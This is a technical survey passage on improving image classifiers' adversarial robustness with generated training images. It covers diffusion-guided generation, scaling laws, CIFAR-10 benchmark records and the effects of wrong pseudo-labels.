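Other generators aim to produce images on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trains a diffusion model on adversarial images so that the images it generates already fool the classifier, and proposes using them as training data, for instance for rare classes in medicine. *NatADiff* (2025) steers images towards the boundary with another class by adding visual features of that class. This can make a strong attack, but it is risky for training because the original label becomes less certain as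 an image contains more of the second class.

### Pushing generated images apart

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, began by calculating where synthetic points would help most, and the answer was not the boundary. In their model, two classes have bell-shaped distributions centred on μ and −μ. The synthetic points have the same spread but are centred on cμ and −cμ, and a classifier trained on n real points gives them pseudo-labels. Under the conditions of the theorem, a linear classifier reaches an expected robust error of at most 0.1% if the number of synthetic points is at least

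$$\frac{288\,n}{c}\,\epsilon^{2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of dimensions. Doubling c halves this number. With c above 1, the synthetic classes are further apart than the real ones, so many of the new points lie behind their class as seen from the boundary. Real data are thin there too, but the labels are much safer.

In a simulation with ten synthetic points, robust accuracy was 46% for c = 0.5, 66% for c = 1 and 76% for c = 1.5. With 100 points it was 78%, 82% and 83%, so the position of the points mattered more when there were fewer of them.

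This may not carry over well to neural networks. The classifier in the theorem is essentially an average of all its training points, so distant points affect it most. A network usually has low loss on points far from its boundary, so it learns little from them. Placing points along μ also requires knowing the direction that separates the classes, much as Rajput and colleagues' ideal points require knowing the best boundary.

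For images, Ouyang and colleagues replace this unknown direction with a contrastive loss, which compares each image with the others in its batch:

$$\ell(x,x_p)=-\log\frac{\exp(h(x)\cdot h(x_p)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(h(x)\cdot h(x_k)/\tau)}$$

Here x_p is a partner that x should resemble, in the simplest version the same image one step earlier in the generation process. The x_k are the other images in the comparison, and τ controls how strongly the most similar ones count. At step t, the diffusion model normally predicts the noise n_θ in the current image and removes it. The guided version instead uses

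$$n_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(x_t,x_p)$$

so each step also lowers the contrastive loss and pushes the image away from the others. Another version of the loss gives extra weight to similar-looking images that probably belong to other classes.

These losses don't quite do what is best according to the theorem. When Ouyang and colleagues tried several versions on two bell-shaped classes, most of them spread the points of each class into a ring. Only a version that used the class labels clearly separated the classes. Their CIFAR-10 generator doesn't use class labels, so its guidance may have increased variety more than separation. They noticed that guidance sometimes changed what an image showed, but this needn't make the label wrong, because the images are pseudo-labeled only after they are generated.

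### Placement compared with quantity

Few experiments keep the number of points fixed and change only where they lie. One of the best is by Ouyang and colleagues, who added equal numbers of either guided or unguided images to CIFAR-10, trained the same kind of network on each resulting set, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. DDPM and DDIM are two ways of sampling from a diffusion model, and DDIM is the faster.

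| Generated images | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, unguided | 56.29% | 57.83% | 59.85% |
| DDIM, guided | 56.60% | 58.24% | 59.99% |
| DDPM, unguided | 56.30% | 58.28% | 59.03% |
| DDPM, guided | 56.18% | 58.62% | 59.74% |

Robust accuracy was 50.42% without generated images, and the first 50,000 unguided images added almost six percentage points. Guidance changed the result by −0.1 to +0.7 points, with an average gain of 0.3. Increasing the number of unguided images from 50,000 to 200,000 added 1.5 to 2 points, so guidance helped about as much as generating 25% to 30% more images. Guidance also added little on traffic signs, where unguided images raised robust accuracy from 46.0% to 56.0% and guidance raised it to 56.3%.

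Ghosh and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that placement matters, since their selected images outperformed an equal number of random ones by three points. But they prioritized images near a class boundary, and regions near a boundary aren't necessarily sparse.

Paknezhad and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 128, 256 or 512 labelled images per class and added one unlabelled point per labelled image. The added points were either noise far from the data, photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, or synthesised images. All three kinds went through the same loss, which uses no labels, so wrong labels can't explain the differences in robustness. Against single-step attacks and PGD, the networks trained with noise were slightly less robust than the others. Noise is still useful to anyone who can't collect more images, because it is very easy to generate. However,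 the result is evidence against the idea that emptier regions are better places for new points. None of the studies covered here repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, or tested images from a measured low-density region, such as Sehwag and colleagues', against the same number of ordinary images.

These experiments are difficult partly because moving a point into a sparse region often brings it closer to another class and makes its label less certain. Xiong and colleagues found that most studies examine one property of the data at a time, although the properties are hard to adjust independently.

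Poorly placed synthetic images can do harm. Ouyang and colleagues tried several rules for selecting from their guided images, under a slightly stricter test. With 50,000 images, keeping those with the highest confidence from the labelling classifier gave a robust accuracy of 53.9%, while keeping those with the largest gradient of the ordinary loss gave 49.5% and lower clean accuracy. With a million images, the two rules differed by only 0.3 points. Images with a large gradient are often ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and Ramesh and colleagues got better results by removing them.

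The choice of points also mattered in a test on language models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports 78% robustness after training on 16 prompts per harmful behaviour that were likely to work on an undefended model, and 39% after training on 16 prompts per behaviour that were not likely to work.

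## Experiments that add millions of generated images

In the comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, adding more generated images improved robustness far more than steering them did. Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2021 has come from experiments that add far more images. Robust accuracy has risen from 57% to about 75% with up to 300 million generated images. Researchers usually also enlarged the network and trained it for longer, so it is hard to tell how much the images contributed.

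### Why robust learning needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning in a simple model. Each input has d values. One class is centred on a vector θ, whose entries we can take to be 1 or −1, and the other on −θ. Every value includes random noise with standard deviation σ. To estimate θ, the learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class and averages all n examples.

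Suppose d is 3,072 and σ is 5, so the noise in each value is five times the signal. A classifier built from a single example is still wrong on only about 1.5% of inputs, because weak evidence from 3,072 values adds up. But if an attacker can shift every value by 0.25, the classifier is wrong on about half of them. Its estimate of θ includes all the noise in that one example, so it gives many values far too much weight, which the attacker exploits. Averaging five examples reduces the noise enough to lower the error under the same attack to about 1%.

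With n examples, the noise in each entry of the estimate is σ/√n. An attack of size ε therefore gains about εσ/√n per value, against a signal of 1, so n has to be of the order ε²σ². One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as σ is at most of the order of the fourth root of d. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness is of the order

$$n \sim \epsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}.$$

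Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. So for a fixed ε, the gap between ordinary and robust learning grows in proportion to √d.

The extra examples don't need human labels, as *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) independently showed. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples gives pseudo-labels to the rest. If 85% of these are right, the wrong ones cancel part of the signal and leave about 70% of it, while the noise shrinks with every added example. The theorem by Ouyang and colleagues extends Carmon and colleagues' result, which corresponds to c = 1. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, and RobustBench lists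 their network at 59.5% robust accuracy. The training method they built on reached 53.1% without extra photographs, on a slightly different network.

This theory doesn't carry over directly to generated images. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, a generator fitted to n training examples would centre its samples on the average of those examples, which includes their noise. Training on a million such samples would produce the same fragile classifier. If generated images help in practice, the generator must have learned something from the training photographs that a classifier trained on them did not.

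### Generating a million training images

Gowal and colleagues first train two models on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a generator and an ordinary classifier. They produce all the generated images in advance, and the classifier, which is 95.7% accurate on test images, gives each one a pseudo-label. They then adversarially train a new network on both sets of images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,g(x))\Big]$$

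Here g(x) is the pseudo-label of the unaltered generated image, and α is the weight of the real images. In practice, α is the share of real images in each training batch.

Their largest network was a WideResNet-70-16, with 70 layers and 16 times the width of the basic design. The best earlier results with this architecture were 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with extra real photographs. With a million generated images, it reached 63.58%. With 100 million and five times as much training, it reached 66.10%, slightly more than with the real photographs. Generated images could also replace the real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its creators had withdrawn over offensive content.

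Small networks benefited too. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 50.6% to 58.5% with 100 million generated images, overtaking the much larger WideResNet trained without them. Robust accuracy also rose from 30.0% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.8% to 60.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet the gain was less than one percentage point.

### Why even blurry images help

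Gowal and colleagues also tested a very crude generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the pixel values of its 5,000 training images and sampled 100,000 new images, which look like coloured blurs. Adding these images still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when real images made up 80% of each batch, and every share of real images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement. The gain is small but probably real, since ten runs without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

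To explain it, they looked for conditions under which training on generated images could match training on the true distribution. If the network and the computing budget are unlimited, three conditions are enough:

- The labelling classifier is right about every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an image that lies within ε of a realistic one and fools the labelling classifier, because such an image would bring a contradictory label into training.
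- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing, however small.

None of these requires most of the generated images to look realistic. A sufficiently large network can fit the blurry images and still learn from the rare good ones. A smaller network has to divide its capacity between the two, so the distribution of generated images should be close to that of real images.

They tested this by treating the output of BigGAN, an image generator, as the real world, so they could control how much of it the training data covered. The training images were 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images. Robust accuracy rose as that 1% covered more classes, and large networks gained the most. With all ten classes covered, the WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy was 17 points higher than the ResNet-18's.

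They also compared several generators on the real task. Using a network's features to measure distance, they found each generated image's nearest neighbour among equal numbers of training, test and other generated images. An ideal generator would split these neighbours evenly among the three sets. The table includes FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the average and spread of features in generated and real images, with lower values being better. Robust accuracy is for a WideResNet-28-10, which reached 54.4% without generated images.

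| Generator | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is another generated image | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 3.2 | 60.7% |

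DDPM, a diffusion model, gave the best result, although StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID. Mixup's images added little that was new, because for 90% of them the nearest neighbour was a training image.

### Robustness on generated and real images

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, asked how much robustness on generated images says about robustness on real ones. They call the generator's output a proxy distribution. Let r(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. Moving an image by some distance t can change r by at most t, as long as the correct label stays the same. Now match every real image with a generated image of the same class so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance W, and therefore

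$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[r]\,\big|\le W.$$

The bound holds for every classifier, but it is too loose to guarantee anything about CIFAR-10. Two different photographs usually lie many times ε apart, so W is likely to be much larger than the distances that matter for robustness. The bound also assumes correct labels.

Sehwag and colleagues test how close generated images are to real ones by training a network to tell them apart while an attacker perturbs both. If the network still succeeds under large perturbations, the two distributions are far apart. This measure predicted how well robustness would transfer from different generators. With 10 million diffusion images, their ResNet-18 reached 55.5% robust accuracy and their WideResNet-34-10 reached 60.3%, according to RobustBench.

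Images from a less accurate generator should get less weight. In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) analysed statistical models and found that a good generator helps greatly against strong attacks, and that a poor one can still help to some extent. Their algorithm adjusts the weight of the generated images during training to reduce the error under attack.

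Most other researchers choose a fixed weight by experiment. Their choices suggest that generated images have become more useful. The best share of real images was 80% when the generated images were blurs, while later experiments with better generators used 10% to 30%.

### Better generators

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. Without class labels, EDM has an FID of 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, though people can't see a difference between their images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on a million EDM images for 400 epochs reached 63.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues reached with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. (An epoch here means 50,000 training images, real and generated combined.) With 50 million EDM images, a WideResNet-70-16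 reached 70.69%, a record at the time.

Image quality was one of several changes. EDM received the class as an input, so Wang and colleagues used that class as the label, whereas Gowal and colleagues had used pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues also generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest, which left a million. In the closest comparison, with the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reported 60.7% with a million DDPM images, and Wang and colleagues reached 64.0%. Some of this gain may come from better labels or from the selection.

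In their experiment on TinyImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes at low resolution, the gain in robust accuracy depended heavily on the generator's training data. Robust accuracy was 21.6% without generated images. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised it to 23.4%, while adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The larger gain came partly from the additional real photographs used to train the second generator.

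### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and nearly always used each image only once.

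They also varied image quality. A diffusion model produces worse images when it removes noise in fewer steps, so they could lower the quality without changing the generator. EDM had an FID of 35.5 with five steps and 1.8 with twenty. Including two other generators, they had seven levels of quality, the best with an FID of 1.65.

One of their formulas can be written as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{u}}{D^{q}}+E\,(1+F)^{v}$$

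where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and F is the FID. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. L is the test loss under attack, measured with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that combines the loss on the unaltered image with a penalty for any change in the network's output under attack.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The last term is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Worse images raise the floor and slow the improvement from additional data. With perfect images (F = 0) the fitted floor was 0.48, and with a generator whose FID was 1.76 it was 0.56. A more flexible formula fitted to the same kind of data gave 0.52 and 0.55. Both fits predict a lower floor with perfect images, but the reduction is 0.08 in the first and only 0.03 in the second.

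The law also predicts the best balance between network size and dataset size for a fixed amount of computation. With good images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for about three times as many parameters and three times as many images. With the worst images, more data is less useful, so the same increase in computation calls for a network about five times as large and a dataset less than twice as large.

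By this standard, Wang and colleagues' record network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more than three times as many images. This network reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.71%.

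Extending the curves suggests that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest run. One likely reason for the limit is that some attacked images no longer show their original class. These predictions are uncertain because they go far beyond the data, and the fit covers only one family of networks.

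### Records up to 2026

As of April 2026, the 73.71% network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a trained network to remove small variations of its features around their average, which raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network to 75.28%. But the modification also interferes with the gradients that attacks follow, and an attack designed to get around this lowered the score to 73.10%, below the original network's.

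Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% for a vision transformer that is not on that list. This type of network divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The team reused the 50 million images Wang and colleagues had generated. They also reported 44.1% on CIFAR-100, where the leading result on RobustBench in April 2026 was Wang and colleagues' 42.7%.

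The following table shows how the CIFAR-10 results developed. The fourth column counts every image the network trained on, including repeats.

| Result | Network | Generated images available | Images seen in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best without extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 10 million | 57.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 20 million | 63.6% |
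| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 100 million | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 100 million | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 500 million | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 500 million | 75.0% |

The best result in the table used a sixth as many generated images as the result in the row above, so robust accuracy doesn't simply rise with the number of images. The length of training also increased fifty-fold from the first row to the last.

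### Separating the images from the training

Results can improve without more images. Wu and colleagues used the same 50 million generated images for three training runs. A medium-sized transformer reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs and 72.5% when trained three times as long, and a larger transformer trained five times as long as the first run reached 75.0%. Longer training also made up for having fewer images in Wang and colleagues' results, where a WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.3% with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, and 67.2% with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs.

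However, long training may only be worthwhile because of the generated images. On a small dataset, adversarial training leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training loss keeps improving. Wang and colleagues found that adding EDM images eliminated this problem.

Wu and colleagues also trained the medium-sized transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 56.9% with real images only, 73.6% with generated images only and 73.8% with 10% real images. The runs used the same network and amount of training, so the generated images must account for the difference. But the 17-point gap probably overstates their value, because Wu and colleagues tested each network at the end of training, when the one trained only on real images had probably overfitted. Stopping that run earlier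 might have given a better result.

The generator can also improve robustness without adding images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes training a classifier so that its features for an attacked image resemble a diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. With 20 million generated images, it still added half a percentage point for a WideResNet-28-10. This supports the idea that the generator learns something from the photographs that adversarial training misses, and that generated images are only one way to transfer it to the classifier.

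Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images work. They point to earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. In their tests, networks trained with generated images also needed fewer directions in feature space to keep their accuracy (11 instead of 14). This would fit with Ramesh and colleagues' finding that easy, typical images are particularly useful in adversarial training. However, Bartoldson and colleagues varied image quality separately from the numbers of images and parameters, and found that poor images limit robustness. Differences in quality may matter less once the images are good enough.

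None of these studies isolates the effect of diversity, because a larger set of generated images usually contains more kinds of picture as well as more examples of each kind. Isolating it would require training the same network for the same number of steps on sets of equal size and quality that differ in variety. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment with guided images comes closest to this, and those images helped only slightly.

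### ImageNet and vision-language models

Generated images have recently become more useful on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues added four million of them and tested with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and from 51.6% to 54.9% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points with five million images. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the newer study used a better generator and started from networks pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs.

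The generated images helped only one of the two networks against L2 attacks. Both networks were trained against L∞ attacks. When Huang and colleagues tested them with L2 attacks of size 2, adding the images had raised the ConvNeXt's accuracy from 40.0% to 43.5% but lowered the transformer's from 53.3% to 50.8%.

Adversarial training at this scale can also use real images. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, adversarially trained a CLIP model from scratch on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion images with captions. The images were real, but another model wrote half of the captions, which served as labels. Without training on ImageNet's own labels, the model classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under attacks of up to 4/255. The best earlier model in their comparison, an ordinary CLIP with brief adversarial training on ImageNet, classified 42.5%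 correctly. Both had a clean accuracy of about 75%. The new model was also larger and used higher-resolution images, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference.

More data without adversarial training seems to help much less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used visible changes, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, random colour changes and artistic restyling, with no limit on size. The results therefore can't be compared with AutoAttack scores. Across the models, the average attack success rate followed

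$$\text{attack success (\%)}=55.5-3.16\log_{10}(\text{training images}).$$

This gives an attack success rate of 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, so an 18,000-fold increase in data prevents only about a third of the successful attacks. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because the models with more training data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13-point drop in the success rate. The choice of images also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close, but were trained on about 155 times as many images.

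## Studies of wrong labels on synthetic points

Nobody can check the labels of 300 million generated images by hand, and some are certainly wrong. Adversarial training tolerates many wrong labels, but it does worse when there are many similar classes or when the network trains long enough to memorise the errors.

### Three sources of wrong labels

An attack can change what an image shows while the label stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse. After the ten-step PGD attack they use in training, a person could take the image for a horse, a dog or something in between, but it keeps the label "horse".

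A generator can produce an image of the wrong class. When *Deceptive Diffusion* trained a diffusion model on ordinary MNIST digits, a classifier recognised the requested digit in 99.5% of the generated images but classified 2% of the requested sevens as threes. If those images do show threes, their label, "7", is wrong, but some may be sevens that the classifier misclassified. With text prompts, a class name can also have two meanings. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) describes generators that produced a totally different object when given only the class name. "Crane", for instance, could produce a bird or a construction machine. Giving the generator a real image of the class as well largely fixed this, but it probably also keeps the new images closer to the existing data.

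A labelling model can also mislabel a clear image, for example by giving a generated picture of a deer the pseudo-label "horse". The classifier that Gowal and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 4.3% of real test images, and the same design misclassifies 3.5% on SVHN and 20% on CIFAR-100. If the error rates are the same on generated images, one in five CIFAR-100 pseudo-labels is wrong. The error rate may be higher in sparse regions, because the classifier was trained on few similar images.

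### How often an attack changes what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 on their best network, which then misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, sorted these attacked images into the ten classes and rated their confidence. The people worked at their own pace and then classified the unaltered originals.

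On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, and GPT-4 got 44% right. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly classify the 7,371 images that the network had got right. Under that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%.

They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the right class, or if one rater did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the images that had fooled the network and 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

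Three raters from one team is a small sample. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals, so some of the 727 images were probably unclear before the attack. On the other hand, people would surely misclassify a few of the 7,371 images the raters never saw, so 90.46% is probably too high.

These rates come from a test attack, and training attacks are weaker. Bartoldson and colleagues show the horse as an example of what a training attack can do, but they don't measure how often training attacks do this. They also cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. So as adversarial training makes a network more robust, its own attacks may produce more wrong labels.

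### Networks that ignore real changes

A network that learns to keep its answer when the class has changed has become too insensitive. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the smallest change that gives an image x a new class as

$$\epsilon^{*}(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

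where y is the original class, O is the label a person would give, and ⊥ means "none of these classes". If a network gives the same answer everywhere within a radius larger than ε*(x), it must be wrong about at least one image that people would put in another class.

They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then moved the test digit's pixels towards it by up to ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

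With ε = 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the hand edits on 26%. With ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. All of the raters agreed on 98 out of 100 ordinary digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tried a network proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly and to keep those labels under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program at that radius, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's answers only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but under its definition an unchanged answer is a success even when a 3 has turned into a 5.

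Adversarial training made this problem worse. On the digits that people reclassified at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the people's new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training helped, but for large ε these networks still did worse than the undefended one.

MNIST is an extreme case, since its radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. Some defences use a training radius of 32/255, which is clearly too large.

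### Why separated classes don't guarantee correct labels

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the L∞ distance from every training image to the closest training image of another class. If the balls used in training have a radius larger than half the smallest of these distances, balls from different classes overlap.

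| Dataset | Typical ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, has a few similar cases. For CIFAR-10, the limit is about 27/255, more than three times the usual radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets. They add that the full distribution could contain closer pairs of images from different classes, but such pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

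Both findings can be true because they concern different distances. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between existing images, while Tramèr and colleagues looked for the nearest picture that a person would put in another class, whether or not any dataset contains it.

Suppose the images of one class lie at 0 and those of another at 10, with nothing in between, and people see the second class in everything beyond 3. If each point within 4 of an image gets that image's label, the balls around 0 and 10 don't overlap, so a network can fit both perfectly. But everything between 3 and 4 has the wrong label. The dataset has no images there, so the wrong labels don't lower test accuracy.

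On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 is below the limit of 0.369, yet people gave a different label to a fifth of the altered digits. MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and high in contrast, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered digits.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the inherited labels don't contradict each other and are correct for most images. The human study suggests they are wrong for several percent of images under a strong attack on a very robust network. Larger covering spheres would produce more wrong labels well before reaching the geometric limit.

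### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Uesato and colleagues tested how much wrong pseudo-labels matter by corrupting labels on real CIFAR-10 photographs, whose correct labels they knew. They trained each network on 4,000 images with correct labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. In one series, they replaced randomly chosen labels with random wrong classes. In the other, the labels came from classifiers trained on 500 to 20,000 images, which were wrong 7% to 48% of the time. These errors are systematic, since a weak classifier tends to confuse the same kinds of cat and dog repeatedly.

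Robust accuracy hardly changed between 1% and 20% random label errors, or between 7% and 23% systematic errors. With half the labels randomly wrong, it fell by less than 10 points and was still 8.0 points above the best method that used only the 4,000 labelled images. With 48% systematic errors, it was 6.3 points above that method. Ordinary training was more sensitive to wrong labels, losing almost 0.8 points of clean accuracy for each additional percentage point of systematic error.

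Uesato and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss under attack into the loss on unaltered images and a smoothness loss, which measures how much an attack can change the network's output. The smoothness loss is usually larger. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for instance, classified 87% of unaltered images correctly but only 46% of attacked ones. Training on a deer labeled "horse" pushes the network toward the wrong class, but it also pushes the network to give the same answer for all images close to that one, which is most of what robustness requires.

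Gowal and colleagues ran a similar test with a million generated images, comparing their usual labelling classifier with a much worse one that was 74.5% accurate.

| Network | No generated images | Labels from the 74.5% classifier | Labels from the 95.7% classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.4% | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.1% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

Even when about a quarter of the labels were wrong, the generated images improved robust accuracy. But the errors removed about 40% of the possible gain for the smaller network and nearly 60% for the larger one. Larger networks can memorise more wrong labels, which may explain the difference, though two networks are too few to be sure.

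On CIFAR-100, wrong labels did much more damage. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) reports that clean accuracy fell by around 30% and robustness by around 20% as the share of wrong pseudo-labels grew from 30% to about 50%. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for similar things, such as maples and oaks, so a weak classifier has many more chances to make systematic mistakes. The tolerance that Uesato and colleagues found with ten classes shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

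### How much of the data needs real labels

Correct labels on some of the data can keep pseudo-labels from going astray. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, derive a condition on the labelled share of the data, η:

$$\eta\ge \mathrm{MSR}(\lambda,m)$$

MSR stands for minimum supervision ratio, a number between 0 and 1. The safety margin m shrinks as the dataset grows, and λ controls how far the method trusts the model's own guesses. For each unlabelled point, the method computes the loss under attack, ℓ, for each of the K possible labels and combines the results as

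$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}e^{\lambda \ell_y}\right).$$

Suppose the only two classes are cat and dog, and an image would have a loss of 0.2 as a cat and 2.0 as a dog. If λ is very negative, the result is close to 0.2, so the method uses the model's most probable label, as ordinary pseudo-labelling does. If λ is near zero, the result is close to the average, 1.1. If λ is very large, the result approaches 2.0, so the method uses the loss for the worst possible label.

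When η meets the condition, the loss under attack on new data is, with high probability, at most the training loss plus terms that shrink with more data. The required share of labelled data falls as λ rises and reaches zero for a learner that always assumes the worst label, but that learner's guarantee is weak because its training loss is high. A learner that relies on its own guesses can work with few labels only if the inputs carry a lot of information about the classes, for example by forming clear clusters, and the model can learn this.

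The theorem therefore gives no universal ratio, such as one labelled point for every ten unlabelled ones. MSR depends on the true distribution, so nobody can calculate it for photographs. With 50,000 real images, η is 4.8% if there are a million generated images and 0.05% if there are 100 million, but the theorem doesn't show whether either is enough. It also assumes that the unlabelled points come from the real distribution, but generated images only approximate it.

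### Label noise and robust overfitting

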